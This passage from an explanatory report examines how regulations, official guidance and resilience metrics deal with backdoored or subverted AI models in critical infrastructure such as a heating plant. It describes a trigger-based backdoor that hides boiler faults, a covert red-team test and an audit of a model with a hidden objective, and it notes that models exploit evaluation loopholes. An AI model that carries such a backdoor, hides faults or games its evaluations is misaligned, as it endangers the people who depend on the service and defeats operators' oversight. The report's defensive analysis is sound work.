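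A model that ranks boilers for inspection to prevent accidents would probably still qualify. A model that sets the water temperature to save fuel probably would not, even though an attacker who subverted it could leave thousands of homes cold. The classification is based on the provider's intended purpose rather than on what the model controls, which is what the harm from subversion depends on.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software sold in the EU, and its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. It requires products to protect the availability of "essential and basic functions, also after an incident". A subverted model that answers on time meets that requirement. The Act also requires products to protect data, commands and programs against unauthorised changes. This would cover a swapped weights file, but it is poorly suited to a backdoor that was already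 in the weights when the supplier approved them.

Banks, insurers and other financial firms face stricter rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. DORA counts a function as critical or important if its "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would seriously harm the firm or its compliance with the law. "Defective" is broad enough to include a credit model that approves the wrong loans. Firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year, and the tests must include cyberattacks and switches to backup systems. But a firm could pass by moving its work to a second data centre that runs the same model, with any backdoor it contains.

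The UK's Financial Conduct Authority defines impact tolerances, the limits that firms set on disruption, by a length of time "in addition to any other relevant metrics". Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The scenarios they have to consider include the manipulation of critical data. The rules therefore allow the correctness tolerance that Shelby proposes but don't require one.

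| Rule | Main duties apply from | Does it cover a model that is available but subverted? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, but a fallback is optional |
| Cyber Resilience Act | December 2027 | Partly, through the rule against unauthorised changes |
| DORA | January 2025 | Yes in principle, as defective performance |
| UK impact tolerances | March 2022, in full from March 2025 | Only if the firm sets a tolerance for wrong outputs |

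None of these rules explicitly requires an operator to show that a service stays correct while its model is subverted. The two financial regimes come closest because they require firms to test whole services, but they do not apply to a heating plant. The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers district heating and requires backups and crisis management, but includes no specific test for AI.

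### What official guidance recommends

Guidance for industrial operators is more specific than the law. In 2025, nine security agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. They say operators should set thresholds for making that switch, keep a record of a known-good state, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI.

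Several other recommendations would help even if nobody detected an attack. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI but the AI has no standing connection back into the control network. They advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a human in the loop, and write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also suggest training staff to check the AI's output against vibration sensors and other evidence, including their own senses, which no one can alter through the network.

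The switching thresholds are weaker protection. In the agencies' example, the system switches to its fallback when the AI's outputs fall below performance and safety limits, so somebody has to measure whether the outputs are right. The guidance gives no figures for how wrong the outputs may become, how quickly the switch should happen or how long the fallback should last. Such figures would vary by type of operation, but without them an operator can't tell whether its plan is good enough.

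A worked example in the guidance shows how easily an assessment can overlook resilience. A fictional company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. It would judge the project a success if downtime fell by 25 percent, maintenance costs fell by 15 percent and overall equipment effectiveness rose by 10 percent. The stated risk is that staff might replace equipment too early. The example doesn't mention the opposite error, in which the model reports a failing generator as sound, which a saboteur would want. A subverted model could meet all three targets for a year before hiding a fault.

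NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. One of the framework's outcomes is that an organisation verifies its backups before restoring from them. If the backup is a model, checking the file alone would not rule out a backdoor.

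Both documents are voluntary, but a regulator or an insurer could turn CISA's list into questions, such as when the plant last ran without the AI and who has the authority to switch it off. The operator can answer the first convincingly with a date and a log, but not with a policy document.

### Proposals for critical infrastructure

Two US reports from late 2026 argue that governments should treat the resilience of AI in critical infrastructure as a goal of its own. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, exposing themselves to cyber threats they have struggled with ever since. The paper predicts that AI will gradually replace human labour, leaving fewer people able to intervene or reverse course.

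Pendleton and colleagues argue for acting soon because operators can add safeguards more cheaply while they are still installing AI than after their services depend on it. The heating company, for example, would spend less on keeping its old boiler than on buying a new one after a bad winter. They address their remedies to federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies.

They also point out that the power grid increasingly needs AI, which itself needs power, water and telecommunications. A fallback that runs in another company's data centre may therefore fail in the same blackout as the model it replaces. In a separate column, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI to make sure that one failed component doesn't bring down others. Such tests would reveal shared points of failure, but because they deal with outages, they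 would not by themselves reveal a model that gives wrong answers.

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* focuses on attackers who use AI against industrial controllers. The coalition, an industry group, held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure companies, government and the security community. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover better basic security, AI-enabled defences for industrial systems, and resilience during disruption. Resilience matters most here because an operator needs it whether the attacker used AI, attacked the AI, or did neither.

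The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, adds that the coalition wants protection for old equipment that nobody can update and more money for poorly funded operators. It also quotes the security consultant John Strand, who considers the advice excellent but 15 or 20 years late. He says operators can't easily replace many old systems, and can't even separate some of them from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. If he is right, some plants won't be able to build the barriers that protect a critical function from a subverted model, so they will depend even more on being able to run by hand.

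In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that security executives were more confident than their engineers that industrial systems would survive an attack. The survey also found that detection was getting slower. These are opinions about what would happen, and the disagreement between executives and engineers is a good reason to ask for test results instead.

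### Measuring what survives

The usual way to measure resilience is to plot how well a function performs before, during and after an attack. Performance falls, stays low for a while and then recovers. The area under the curve, divided by the area there would have been without the attack, is the share of the function that survived:

R = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ F(t)/F₀ dt

Here F(t) is performance at time t, F₀ is normal performance and T is the length of the observation period. A score of 1 means the attack had no effect.

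The score depends on what the operator counts as performance. Suppose the heating plant's model normally rates 200 maintenance reports a day, all correctly, and two of them describe serious faults. The plant measures R over ten days for three different attacks, each starting on the third day:

- An outage stops the model for two days. The crew reads 80 reports a day by hand, chosen at random, and rates them correctly.
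- A broad attack makes the model rate 30 percent of all reports wrongly until the end of the period.
- A targeted attack makes it hide one serious fault a day until the end of the period.

| Attack | Reports answered | Reports answered correctly | Serious faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day outage | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Broad attack | 100% | 76% | 76% |
| Targeted attack | 100% | 99.6% | 60% |

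In the first column, the outage looks like the only attack that did damage. Counting correct answers reveals the damage from the broad attack, but the targeted attack still looks harmless because only eight of 2,000 answers were wrong. Only the last column measures the critical function, and it reverses the order of severity. A plant should therefore calculate R from the faults that matter most, using later inspections to establish which ratings were right.

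Even when R is well chosen, outages with the same R can differ in important ways. The lost area is the same for 12 hours without heat and 24 hours at half heat, but pipes are more likely to freeze in the first case, so the operator should report the lowest level as well as the area. R also depends on the observation period. A two-day total outage reduces it to 80 percent over ten days but only to 98 percent over a hundred, so an operator who can choose the period after the attack can raise the score by choosing a longer one.

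*Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rimawi, 2025), a thesis on learning robots, illustrates the first problem. Rimawi studied an industrial robot that learns to classify objects from human demonstrations. The robot acts alone when its confidence in a prediction is high enough and otherwise requests human input. Rimawi disrupted it, for example with simulated darkness, and compared policies for choosing recovery actions in four real experiments and more than 800 simulated ones for each policy. The new policies shortened recovery and made the robot less dependent on people, but the extra computing raised its carbon emissions.

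Rimawi measured performance by the robot's ability to act autonomously. This is reasonable when the disruption is darkness, which lowers the robot's confidence, but not when it is subversion. A subverted robot that confidently put every object in the wrong box would get a perfect score, and its score would fall if it detected signs of a problem and correctly asked for help.

Researchers working with the US Army's research laboratory chose a machine whose performance is easier to observe. In *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* (2023), Michael Weisman, Alexander Kott and colleagues built a test bed that models a truck driving along a route while malware attacks it. The truck has an automated cyber defence and some physical resilience of its own, which they together call "bonware". The experiments are repeatable, so the researchers can fit a simple equation to the truck's performance:

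dF/dt = B(F₀ − F) − MF

M is the strength of the malware, which removes a share of the remaining performance in each unit of time. B is the strength of the bonware, which restores a share of the missing performance. If both are constant, performance settles at F₀ × B/(B + M). For example, with M = 0.2 and B = 0.3 per hour, the truck would settle at 60 percent of normal performance.

The equation is useful because it separates the attack from the defence, which a single score like R does not. It also makes the effect of missing an attack easy to calculate. If every defence needs an alarm and none sounds, B is zero. With M still at 0.2, performance falls to about 14 percent after ten hours (e⁻² ≈ 0.135). Defences that need no alarm keep B above zero from the start.

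The smooth curve works less well for a language model with a backdoor than for a truck that malware slows continuously. The model may perform at 100 percent for months and then make one disastrous error, so its operator has to count errors on critical cases instead of fitting a curve.

### A test with a subverted model

An operator could find out much more by installing a deliberately subverted model and not telling the staff who work with it. At the heating plant, the test might go as follows:

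1. A small control group, including a safety engineer, makes a copy of the plant's model and trains it to rate a boiler as sound whenever the report names a certain contractor. The group confirms that the copy passes the plant's ordinary tests.
2. The group creates harmless faults, such as a wrongly set gauge on a standby boiler, and has reports written about them in that contractor's name. It keeps the list of faults on paper.
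3. It installs the altered model as a routine update on a random day. Sister plants receive a clean update at the same time, and their staff don't know which kind they have.
4. The test runs until the staff have restored correct service or a fixed period, such as 60 days, has passed. The control group stops it immediately if a real danger appears.

The test needs the clean plants because, without them, staff who switch to the fallback at every update would appear to do very well. Keeping the list on paper protects the scoring. Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, and a subverted agent might do the same if it could read or edit the list.

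The control group would record three things: the share of faults the plant caught in time, the time from the first wrong rating to the switch, and the time until the plant was again running correctly on a model or a fallback it had reason to trust. It should not combine them into one number. Suppose two plants produce these results:

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught in time | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
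| Time to switch | Did not switch within 60 days | 9 days |
| Time to recovery | Did not recover within 60 days | 12 days |

Plant A never noticed the attack, but its crew inspects every boiler on a fixed schedule and found all the faults. Plant B noticed the attack and recovered, but only after missing four faults. An examiner interested only in detection would prefer Plant B, although Plant A kept its critical function going better. Plant A still has a serious problem, because the subverted model remains in place and the attacker can look for something the inspections don't cover.

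The 60-day limit also affects how the group reports its results. An average of only the plants that switched would leave out those that never noticed, and would look better than it should. The group should publish the share of all plants that had switched by each date, counting those that had not switched by the end in the total.

One successful test proves little, and even if ten tests all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above 10 percent takes 29 successes in a row. A single plant could not run that many tests without its staff realizing they were being tested, but a company with 40 plants could spread them out. These figures apply only to the kind of attack tested, so the company would have to repeat the series with an instruction hidden in a report, with a false record in the agent's memory,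 and with altered serving software.

No exercise published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done all of this in a working service. The closest precedent in law is DORA's threat-led penetration test, which selected financial firms must undergo at least every three years. Testers attack the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, and only a small control team knows about the test. A firm could add a subverted model to the attack plan, but the rules don't require this.

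An experiment at Anthropic is a closer precedent for testing the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the goal. Three teams found it. The fourth team did not, but like most operators who rent a model, it could only send the model questions and read its answers.

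The teams in that experiment knew they were looking for something wrong, and they had no service to keep running while they looked. Operators with 200 reports to process and no reason for suspicion would probably do worse. The experiment measured whether the teams found the hidden goal, so it provides no figures for correct service or the time to switch.

A heating company could start with an inexpensive test. It could feed archived reports to the altered model in a copy of the plant's software and ask a shift crew to work through them as a training exercise, without mentioning the backdoor. This would show whether the crew's routine checks catch the errors, though people tend to be more alert in an exercise. A live test could follow in July, when a mistake would have little effect on the homes. It would show how quickly the staff switch to working without the model, but not whether the plant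 has enough boilers for January. To test that, the company would have to run without the model on a cold day.
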